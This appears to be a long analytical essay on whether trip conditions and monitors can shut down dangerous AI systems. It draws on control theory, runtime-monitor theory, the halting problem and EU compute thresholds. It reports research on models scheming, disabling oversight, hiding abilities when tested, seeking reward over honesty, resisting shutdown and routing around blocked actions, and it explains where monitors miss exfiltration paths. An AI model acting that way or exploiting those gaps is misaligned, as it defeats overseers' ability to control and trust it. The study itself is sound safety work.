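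A trip condition may therefore be possible even when the dangerous AI state is hidden. Anyone proposing one has to specify the model that links the reading to the harm, the cases on which they tested it, and how anyone would notice that the system had moved outside those cases. Reactor engineers could rely on boiling water behaving the same whether or not someone was measuring it, which may not be true of an AI system.

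## Three kinds of AI hazard: latent, contextual and capability-based

"Dangerous AI" covers three kinds of hazard, which differ in where the danger lies. Reactor engineers who calculate a hidden state, such as whether steam blankets a fuel rod, at least agree on what that state is.

A latent hazard comes from an internal state that no instrument can measure directly, such as an unintended goal or an intention to conceal. A contextual hazard depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what setting, so the same output can be harmless or harmful. A capability-based hazard comes from what a system could do, whether or not it is doing it.

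The three kinds of hazard can be distinguished by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. For example, a company might use an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to look for weak points in its own network. If a thief gives the same agent the same instructions for the same network, the added danger is contextual. If the company is still the user but the agent has acquired a goal of secretly copying the company's data elsewhere, the added danger is latent. The capability-based danger is whatever would disappear if the agent were too unskilled to break into anything.

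One incident can involve all three kinds of hazard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction between "propensity" and "capability". A model might try to avoid a shutdown without knowing which commands would work, while another might be able to block a shutdown but do so only when told to.

### Latent hazards

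In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is observable if its outputs over some finite period, together with its known inputs, determine its internal state. Suppose a car's state is its position and speed. Someone who sees only the position can work out the speed from two successive readings, so the car is observable. Someone who sees only the speedometer can work out how far the car has gone but not where it started, so the car is not observable from the speedometer alone.

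If the state *x* of a linear system changes by *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) and the instrument shows *y* = *Cx*, the system is observable when the rows *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on include as many independent rows as there are state variables. The car has two state variables, position and speed. Position readings give the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the car is observable. The speedometer gives (0, 1) for both rows, so the car is not observable from speed readings alone.

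*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the notion to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It treats the state as the window of recent tokens the model works from. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest, so after enough steps the window holds only tokens an observer has already seen, and the output then determines the state.

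This changes when the provider adds a system prompt, an instruction that stays in the context window but that the user never sees. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different hidden prompts on two older models. In the worst case, even over 100 tokens, about 35 percent of the prompts led to identical text from GPT-2 and about 20 percent did from LLaMA-2-7B. They also constructed a hidden prompt under which LLaMA's answer matched its normal one for a whole sentence and then directed the reader to a suspicious link.

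A user who sees only text may therefore be unable to recover the state. The developer can read the hidden prompt, every parameter (also called a weight) and every intermediate number that the model computes, so the state is fully observable to the developer in the control-theory sense. Observability is necessary for reading a goal but isn't enough, because the developer still lacks a rule that turns billions of numbers into a statement like "this model aims to conceal its errors".

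The other half of the problem is construct validity, a term from measurement theory for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say that a test should define its target clearly, capture the target's structure, agree with other tests of the same thing, and not respond to something else. They rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation on this and two other kinds of validity. By their standard, no study supported a judgement stronger than "weakly plausible" that a property was present. The models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence for a danger is different from evidence against it.

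Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to converse with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he recorded every session and found that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Some scheming experiments have a similar weakness. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then watched whether it would disable an oversight mechanism. A model that does so may have an unintended goal, or it may only be following a forcefully worded instruction.

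Two models might both report honestly on their work, one because its developers want honesty and the other because honesty scores well with the grader, the automated process that marks outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically, so telling them apart would require evidence other than records of their outputs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They further trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking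 a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose target they knew. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

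This is about as close as anyone has come to a validated reading of a latent state, but it would make a poor trip variable. It requires retraining two copies of the model, so it can't monitor a system in operation. The result applies only to certain kinds of task, since a model may track its grader in coding but not in ordinary chat. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, which would be the concealment that people fear most.

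Concealment also undermines the error calculation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that scheming may include deceiving the people who run the test. Engineers calculating an industrial setpoint can add a bias in full because they know a bound on it. Here the bias from concealment would be largest in the systems the trip is meant to catch, and nobody has a bound for it.

### Contextual hazards

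A network scan sends a short request to each address on a network and lists the machines and services that answer. Security testers run scans to find forgotten machines before anyone else does, and intruders run them to find a way in. Suppose an AI agent runs the same scan on a network twice, once for a tester with the owner's permission and once for an intruder. The commands, the replies and the agent's internal numbers could all be the same.

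A trip that reads only the agent cannot separate an intruder from a tester when both produce the same reading, however good the instrument. It is equally likely to stop either one, so a trip that catches 90 percent of intruders also stops 90 percent of testers. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem and gives an example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial AI services blocked its staff from analysing the traces of an attack on the company, so the staff ran an openly available model on their own computers.

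The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, and the wind is part of the environment because the plant's designers can't control it. A hazard must also be a state that designers should prevent. "Aircraft in flight" isn't a hazard, even though it could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, because an aircraft that never flies is useless.

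"The agent scans a network" is too broad to be a hazard, just as "aircraft in flight" is. Scanning leads to a loss in the worst conditions, when an intruder is instructing the agent, but the tester also needs the agent to scan. The hazard has to be defined more narrowly, for example as "the agent scans a network without the owner's permission". That state is worth preventing, and its definition includes a fact about the world outside the agent.

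Relations of this kind can still make good trip conditions. One of the handbook's hazards is two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation. Detecting this requires tracking both aircraft, as radar can. For a scan, the counterpart is a record of who may scan which addresses and when. The trip condition could then be "the agent sends a request to an address outside the permitted list", and two observers would agree on whether it had been met.

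A user's claim to be authorised cannot replace a record of authorisation. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, write that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation and often judge a target by its address. An address that looks like a practice machine's may lead to a real server, and one that looks like a famous website's may lead to a test copy. They want agents to examine the target before deciding, which would establish what the target is but not whether its owner agreed. According to *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused more often when users said they had authorisation, perhaps because attackers often say the same. The paper contrasts this with real security work, where authorisation is explicit, auditable and tied to a role.

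A record could greatly reduce the number of legitimate scans that a trip stops. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 scans come from intruders, that 99 percent of legitimate scans have a valid record, and that intruders manage to steal or forge one 2 percent of the time. A trip that acts whenever the record is missing would stop 98 of the 100 intruder scans and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. About half of all trips would be spurious, but without the record, a trip that stopped 98 intruder scans would also stop about 9,700 legitimate ones.

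The record shows whether someone has permission but not what their purpose is, so an authorised tester who sells the results would still pass. Someone also has to keep the record up to date, just as reactor operators have to type in the power tilt.

### Capability-based hazards

Some definitions of danger do not depend on the user's purpose. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, define the weaponisation of AI as either its intentional use to cause harm or an "objective immediate capability" to do so. They include capability because intent is difficult to prove and relying on it is not enough for prevention. Under this definition, a system that can design new pathogens counts as a weaponised capability, whatever its developer intended.

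Philosophers call such a property a disposition. A glass is fragile even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. The obvious analysis is a conditional: a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a similar account for AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a way of wording the request, under which it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

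They put "tried" in quotation marks because their argument doesn't depend on the model having a mind. For instance, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. If someone tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer isn't evidence that the model can add. Changing 23 to 24 would show this, since the answer would still be 57.

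Because the definition requires reliable success only under "some" conditions, a capability is easier to establish than to rule out. One set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish it, but a model that fails under ten sets might still succeed under an untested eleventh.

The philosopher C. B. Martin found a further problem with conditionals of this kind. In his example, retold in *Minkish dispositions*, a dead wire is connected to a machine called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would give a current if touched, although it is dead when untouched. The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. Dispositions that vanish when tested are called "finkish". David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, adds a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable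 the moment something strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet Lewis holds that it is fragile because it is physically identical to other fragile glasses from the same production line.

He repairs the analysis by looking for the causal basis, which is the property that, together with the blow, would cause the glass to break if the glass kept that property long enough. *Minkish dispositions* argues that this analysis also fails, but the idea of a causal basis is useful for AI even if it does not yield a perfect definition.

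A model that underperforms when it detects a test is not normally finkish in the strict sense, though it looks finkish from outside because the ability seems to disappear whenever anyone checks. In Martin's cases, the test removes the basis of the disposition, whereas a test of an AI model normally leaves its weights unchanged. The model has the ability throughout but doesn't fully use it. An AI service would be strictly finkish if its provider switched to a weaker model whenever testers logged in.

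In the opposite case, the test creates the ability it finds. This is a practical worry because testers sometimes train a model a little further to bring out its full ability, and the training may supply an ability the model lacked. Harding and Sharadin treat the further-trained model as a new one. They add that if very little training was enough, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

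Content filters resemble the sorcerer. A model combined with a perfect filter would lack the harmful ability, because the filter would block every harmful output, but Harding and Sharadin say that the model itself retains it. Similarly, training a model to refuse makes attempts rarer but mostly leaves the ability in place, and further training can easily undo the refusals.

### What shutdown leaves behind

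Lewis notes that a reverse electro-fink that is fast but not instantaneous is just a sensitive circuit-breaker. An industrial trip works on the same principle. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives the example of a flammable object that someone douses with water as soon as a flame comes near, which removes the basis of its flammability before it can ignite. A trip likewise ends the dangerous condition while the harm is still developing. When a vessel's pressure climbs too high, a trip cuts off the heat and feed, which brings the pressure back down.

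A model's capabilities have their basis in its weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, whatever hardware it runs on, so every copy of the file has the same capabilities. Switching off the computers stops the model from using them, but the file remains in storage, as do any copies that customers, thieves or the public have made. If the developer holds the only copy and keeps it offline, nobody can use the capabilities for as long as that lasts, but guards and locks provide that protection, not the trip. A pressure trip can be reset once the pressure is normal, whereas a model that was over a capability threshold before the shutdown will be over it at every restart.

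Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that if a system is to be shut down once its general capability is high enough, it may by then be able to prevent the shutdown. His unorthodox proposal is to give the system the primary goal of being shut down, and a useful task as its second choice. The developer puts the system in a deliberately weak enclosure that it could break out of if it had any worrying ability, and places an off-switch just outside. Gaining such an ability would then trigger the shutdown, as pressure opens a safety valve, without anyone having to measure the ability.

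Conitzer lists several objections himself. The developer has to guess in advance which abilities matter, and may be tempted to strengthen the enclosure after each shutdown to get the work done. Training may also fail to give the system the goal of being shut down. The valve works only if the system really has that goal, so under this last objection the capability-based hazard becomes a latent one again.

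The table sets the three kinds of hazard against the five requirements for a trip condition.

| Requirement | Latent | Contextual | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable readable in operation | Fails: the numbers are readable, the goal is not | Fails from the model alone; can pass with a record of permissions | Fails: ordinary operation shows only the abilities in use |
| A validated link to harm | Fails: validation so far covers a few models with known targets | Can pass for narrow rules, such as a list of permitted addresses | Partly: tests differ from real use, and harm also depends on users |
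| A known bound on error | Fails: concealment adds a bias of unknown size | Can pass if someone audits the records | Fails on one side: a test can miss an ability |
| Enough time to act | Unknown: the first sign may be the harmful act | Can pass if the check comes before the action | Passes if testing comes before use; may fail once the system can resist |
| A shutdown that removes the hazard | Fails for goals stored in the weights | Passes for that use; the user may turn to another system | Fails: the weights and copies remain |

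### Plants have hidden and contextual hazards too

A process engineer might object that plants also have latent and contextual hazards, and have operated with them for decades. Nobody sees steam form on a fuel rod, and whether a toxic release kills anyone depends on the wind. Plants still have many trips, so such hazards don't rule out trip conditions.

For latent hazards, the objection only partly succeeds, because reactor engineers could check their formula against real boiling on heated rods. Uuk and colleagues left agreement with an established measure, a standard kind of validity, out of their ratings because no such measure exists for the properties they studied. The closest AI equivalent to the heated rods is a model deliberately trained to have a known goal, but a goal that arises unplanned may leave different traces. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that realistic tests for the most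 dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly.

Plant engineers handle contextual hazards by assuming the worst surroundings. They treat any release as if the wind were blowing towards the town. This has little downside because no operator ever wants a release. The same policy works for AI outputs that hardly anyone has a good reason to request, but it fails for the network scan because it would stop every tester. Jones and colleagues propose that agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide by context in all other cases. They say most security work falls into that last group. Hospitals and power companies need testers too, so the rule of always refusing would also block some legitimate work.

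Plants also have something like capability-based hazards. A fuelled reactor could melt down at any time, but regulators deal with that possibility through licences and the choice of site, and trips act only on excursions from normal operation. For an AI system, the corresponding excursion would be the harmful use of a capability. Detecting that use again raises the problem of telling a tester's scan from an intruder's.

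## What a monitor can decide from a system's behaviour so far

A trip can act only on the readings received so far. For some conditions, those readings can at some point prove a violation, but for others no finite record ever could, even with perfect instruments. Computer scientists have worked out which conditions fall into each group for software monitors (programs that watch another program and can stop it), and their results also apply to AI agents.

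### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program ends. A property is a set of such runs. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a run in *P*. "The agent never deletes a backup" is a safety property, because a violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing the agent does later can undo it.

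A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite stretch of behaviour can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "The agent eventually reports every error it finds" is a liveness property. An agent that has kept quiet about an error for a year might still report it tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a violation.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent stays in the test environment until a reviewer approves it, and a reviewer does eventually approve it" combines a safety property, that the agent doesn't leave before approval, with a liveness property, that approval eventually comes. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The agent reports every error within an hour" is violated once an hour has passed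 since an error without a report.

### Monitors that watch and halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the rules. Such a monitor observes only one run, so whether a run is allowed can't depend on other runs. It can't observe future steps, so it can't let a violation pass because later steps might make up for it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these three conditions are safety properties, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

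One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first state to the second. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates the program.

A monitor that can only terminate a program cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the rule is that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. The violation occurs at an exact moment, but terminating the program can't prevent it, because the user is still waiting and the program can no longer provide the resource. Similarly, dropping a reactor's control rods doesn't stop decay heat. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, found that the formal class in earlier work, including Schneider's, still included policies that no such monitor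 could enforce, and they corrected it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that send email, move money and edit files. The monitor is a gate that inspects each action before it happens. It must block every forbidden sequence of actions without interfering with permitted ones. Ray proves that a gate can do this only for safety policies, and only if it can work out from the record whether the policy still holds. For example, a gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't recall a payment once it is made, and blocking the payment would interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

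A monitor can enforce a daily limit on transfers because it only has to keep a running total. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data. Ray's exact result assumes that this judgement is always right. If it can be wrong, the designer has to trade missed violations against false blocks.

Blocking a single action may also be weaker than halting the agent. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. According to the survey, current runtime monitors guarantee safety only for the next step or a short stretch ahead.

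### Conditions on several runs

Suppose a program must not reveal a secret bit, and in one run it prints 1. A monitor cannot tell from this run alone whether the program leaked the secret or prints 1 whatever the secret is. It would be able to tell only by seeing another run with a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term hyperproperty in *Hyperproperties* for a condition on a set of runs, whereas an ordinary property is a condition on each run separately. Finkbeiner (2025) notes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness are hyperproperties.

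Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and collect a finite set of unfinished runs. A condition is "*k*-safety" if every violation can be proved with at most *k* of these runs. The ban on revealing the bit is 2-safety if the program is deterministic and a violation means printing different values. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any *k*-safety condition on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. So in principle, a monitor could watch two copies and stop both when their outputs differ.

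"Conceals its abilities" also seems to be a condition on several runs. If a model fails a task in a test, an observer can't tell from that run alone whether the model is hiding the ability or lacks it. One way to define concealment is as doing worse when there are signs of a test. For a deterministic model, the absence of concealment would then be a 2-safety condition, because two runs could prove a violation if the model failed a task when there were signs of a test and succeeded at the same task when there were none.

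But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one such pair proves little, and a monitor has to compare success rates instead. No finite set of runs can prove that a condition on these rates has been violated. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar condition, a limit on the mean response time over all runs. However slow the runs so far, enough quick ones could still bring the mean down. If a model solves 90 of 100 tasks in ordinary use and 40 of 100 similar tasks that look like tests, the gap is more than seven standard errors. That is overwhelming statistical evidence, but not the proof that a safety property allows. An engineer could accept such evidence at a stated confidence level, as in the 95/95 criterion.

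Even then, the comparison shows that signs of a test lower the model's performance, but not why. The wording of the test may have confused the model, and an intention to conceal would remain a latent hazard. A monitor watching a deployed agent also sees only one run at a time. A developer could run a second copy in a simulation, much as Højmark and colleagues compared two retrained copies of o3, but someone has to build the simulation and keep it realistic.

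Some conditions on several runs also can't be checked by any monitor. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) gives an example that would take an infinite set of observations to check. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) concludes that AI agents' guardrails can't enforce a condition about purpose that depends on comparing runs, because they watch single runs.

### The trip set

Let *H* be the set of harmful states, and let τ (tau) be the time needed to detect danger and stop the system, including the interval between readings. The trip set is

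*T* = {all states from which the system can reach *H* within τ}.

A state is in *T* if its worst-case process safety time is at most τ. For example, if the liquid in a tank rises by at most two centimetres a minute and the valve takes five minutes to close, *T* consists of all levels within ten centimetres of the rim.

A trip variable *v* with setpoint *s* has to meet two conditions:

- *v* ≥ *s* in every state in *T*, so that the trip never misses.
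- *v* ≥ *s* only seldom in normal operation, so that spurious trips are rare.

The setpoint also needs a margin for instrument error, as it does in a reactor. The signs are reversed for variables that are dangerous when low, such as coolant flow.

"The system never enters *T*" is a safety property, so it is at least the right kind of condition for a monitor. But specifying it requires a set of harmful states, *H*. If the harm is a relation between several runs, no single state contains it, so no state belongs in *H*.

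Under this definition, no trip variable can work if *T* includes states that are common in normal operation, because a variable that never misses a state in *T* must trip in those states too, however accurate the instrument is. *T* is larger when the stop is slow or when the system can do a lot in a short time.

### A file-handling agent

Suppose a company's AI agent reads customer files and writes summaries, and the harm is customer data leaving the company's network. A log entry takes half a second to reach the monitor, checking it takes another half second, and stopping the agent and cutting its connection takes one second, for a total of two seconds. The agent takes 0.2 seconds to read a file, 0.3 seconds to prepare a message and 0.1 seconds to transmit it. The table gives the shortest time to harm from several states, first when the agent sends messages directly and then when a rule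 holds every outgoing message for three seconds.

| State of the agent | Time to harm, direct sending | Time to harm, three-second hold |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, with access to files and network | 0.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Has just read a customer file | 0.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Has just given the command to send | 0.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Gave the command two seconds ago | Harm already done | 1.1 s |

With direct sending, the agent is always within two seconds of harm, even when idle, so *T* covers the whole time it is running. A trip that never missed would act as soon as someone switched the agent on. Waiting for the send command would make the trip finish 1.9 seconds too late.

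The hold makes a trip possible. A message with customer data now spends 1.1 seconds in the hold before it enters *T*, so a trip that acts when the message reaches the hold has 1.1 seconds to stop the agent. A faster monitor or a better sensor would not have been enough, because stopping the agent takes a full second, so the designers had to slow the agent down. A gate like Ray's goes further and lets no message out until the check is complete.

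The monitor still has to recognise customer data. Strictly, this means determining whether the contents of the files influenced the message. That is a question of information flow, and therefore concerns a hyperproperty. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy that guarantees there is none. Here that policy could be his rule against sending after reading. The trip variable is then a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when a message arrives in the hold after the agent has read any customer file, and the setpoint is 1.

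Stopping every job in which the agent sends a message after reading customer files would cause many spurious trips. Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs a day. It reads customer files in 300 of them and then sends a message in 60 of those, but only one message contains customer data. The trip would stop all 60 jobs, including the 59 that sent no customer data. A list of approved recipients could reduce the number of spurious trips without requiring anyone to judge what a message means.

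As Schneider warns, the rule also works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the system can send messages, and there may be many, some of them buried deep inside it. An agent that can open web pages, for instance, could put customer data into the address it requests. If the agent can save notes between jobs, the flag must carry over from one job to the next, or the agent could read a file in one job and send its contents in another.

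### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a broader objection in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that no procedure can recognise harmful programs in general, so a sufficiently powerful AI system cannot be contained. They base this on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Their argument has six steps.

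1. No procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved this in the 1930s. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the verdict is "halts" and halting if the verdict is "runs forever". The verdict would be wrong either way.

2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a procedure called Harm always finishes and correctly decides whether any given program, on any given input, will harm people.

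3. Take any program *M* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *M* on *I* in isolation and then carries out an action that harms people.

4. The isolated run harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if *M* halts on *I*.

5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *M* halts. Since *M* and *I* could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

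6. A superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any human, could run any program, and its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would require Harm, so no procedure can guarantee containment.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may therefore be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But the theorem covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that structural properties, such as having a description with at most 100 states, remain decidable.

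The proof that Harm can't exist is sound, but the inference from it to a particular AI system is much weaker. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers need a verdict only on the program they are building, not on every possible program. There is no general procedure for proving or refuting mathematical statements either, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues try to apply their result to a particular system by assuming that the machine can run any program. But a person with pencil and paper could also do that in principle, as CSER points out, and designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

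This reply is convincing for a system with a fixed set of tools, but less convincing for agents that continually write and run new code. Pérez-Acle (2026) studies the second case in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, where an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code which ones may run. If the rule bans a specified action, such as opening a safe, anyone who runs a forbidden program for long enough will see it break the rule, but no procedure can clear every safe program. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. That program obeys the ban only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true.

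### Limited time, stricter rules and simpler systems

A trip has to detect danger, which is the easier side of this asymmetry, but it must do so while there is still time to stop. Whether a state is in *T* depends only on what can happen within τ. A computer takes a finite number of steps in two seconds, so running a program on a given input in isolation for two seconds shows whether it will do something forbidden in that time.

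However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, do about as much work as running the program for the whole period. The proof again uses a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. In a demonstration with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, a checker that simulated only half the period was always wrong about the program written to defeat it, while one that simulated the full period was always right. Looking two seconds ahead can therefore take about two seconds on a similar machine, and unless the agent waits, the warning will come too late.

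Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle found that 1.6 percent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. These results are reassuring about accidents, but less so about a capable AI system trying to get a harmful program past the checker, because random programs are not written to deceive.

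A checker can also be fast and never let anything harmful through if it is allowed to refuse some safe programs. Operating systems already use one, the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. To measure how many safe models a crude rule would refuse, Pérez-Acle took all possible models of a very simple kind and admitted only those that contained no forbidden action anywhere. The rule admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. The refused safe models correspond to spurious trips, and in this experiment their share grew with the number of states.

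Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. Industrial trips have always had a nonzero error rate too.

The remaining option is to build systems that are easier to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from a finite set of operations, each proven to be aligned, and guaranteeing that the system always halts. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that such restrictions would make a system too narrow for society's hardest problems. CSER disagrees because those problems are not arbitrary programs. Developers don't build current language models from components proven to be aligned.

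It is more practical to verify the rules around the model. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that controls which actions an agent may take. A language model looks for either a proof that the policy can never lead to a specified bad state or a sequence of actions that leads there. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies any proof of safety. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, enough that a person could overlook a gap. The proof holds whatever the model's goals are, provided that every action passes through the engine.

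The halting argument still rules out a universal trip condition that stops any AI system whenever it is going to cause harm and never otherwise. If a system can run arbitrary code, its designers have to accept some spurious trips or missed harms, or else limit how long programs run and spend the computation needed to check them. But the argument also depends on harm being specified in advance, which it often isn't in practice. The harmful action is a labelled instruction in the proof and a specified event in Pérez-Acle's model, whereas anyone writing a trip condition for a real agent must first decide which states belong in *H*.

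## Training compute as a setpoint

Lawmakers have mostly avoided deciding which states of an AI system count as harmful. Their best-known thresholds apply instead to training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a system before it does anything. Training compute is the closest thing AI regulation has to a pressure or a water level. It is a number with a unit, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider with the right records can check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that it costs little to calculate and that a developer who reduces it generally gets a weaker model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a rule based on compute spares small firms.

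### Counting the operations

In training, a language model predicts the next token over and over in a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. With 24 trillion tokens, the same model would be just above the threshold.

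An inspector can calculate the same total from the hardware. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of full speed (an illustrative figure), 10,000 of these chips would take 93 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The two counts should roughly agree, and a large gap would suggest that the developer had left something out.

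People disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, usually adds about 1 percent, and 14 percent in the largest case they cite for a general-purpose model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on pre-training, 1.2 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning and 1 × 10²⁴ on synthetic data. The EU's total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold, while Heim and Koessler's is 20 percent under it.

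*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting still more, including abandoned training runs and any "teacher" model that helped train the final one. It would exclude work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage such work. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of under $6 million, as a warning. That figure left out the more powerful model that, according to the paper, DeepSeek-V3 had learned from.

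Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, growth covers the gap in the example above in only two months. This is a good answer if crossing the line leads to a closer look, but not if it shuts something down, because two inspectors could then assess the same run and disagree about whether it had to stop.

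### What happens when a model crosses the line

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A model can be covered even if its developer never releases it, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

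The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold, for example because many businesses use it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

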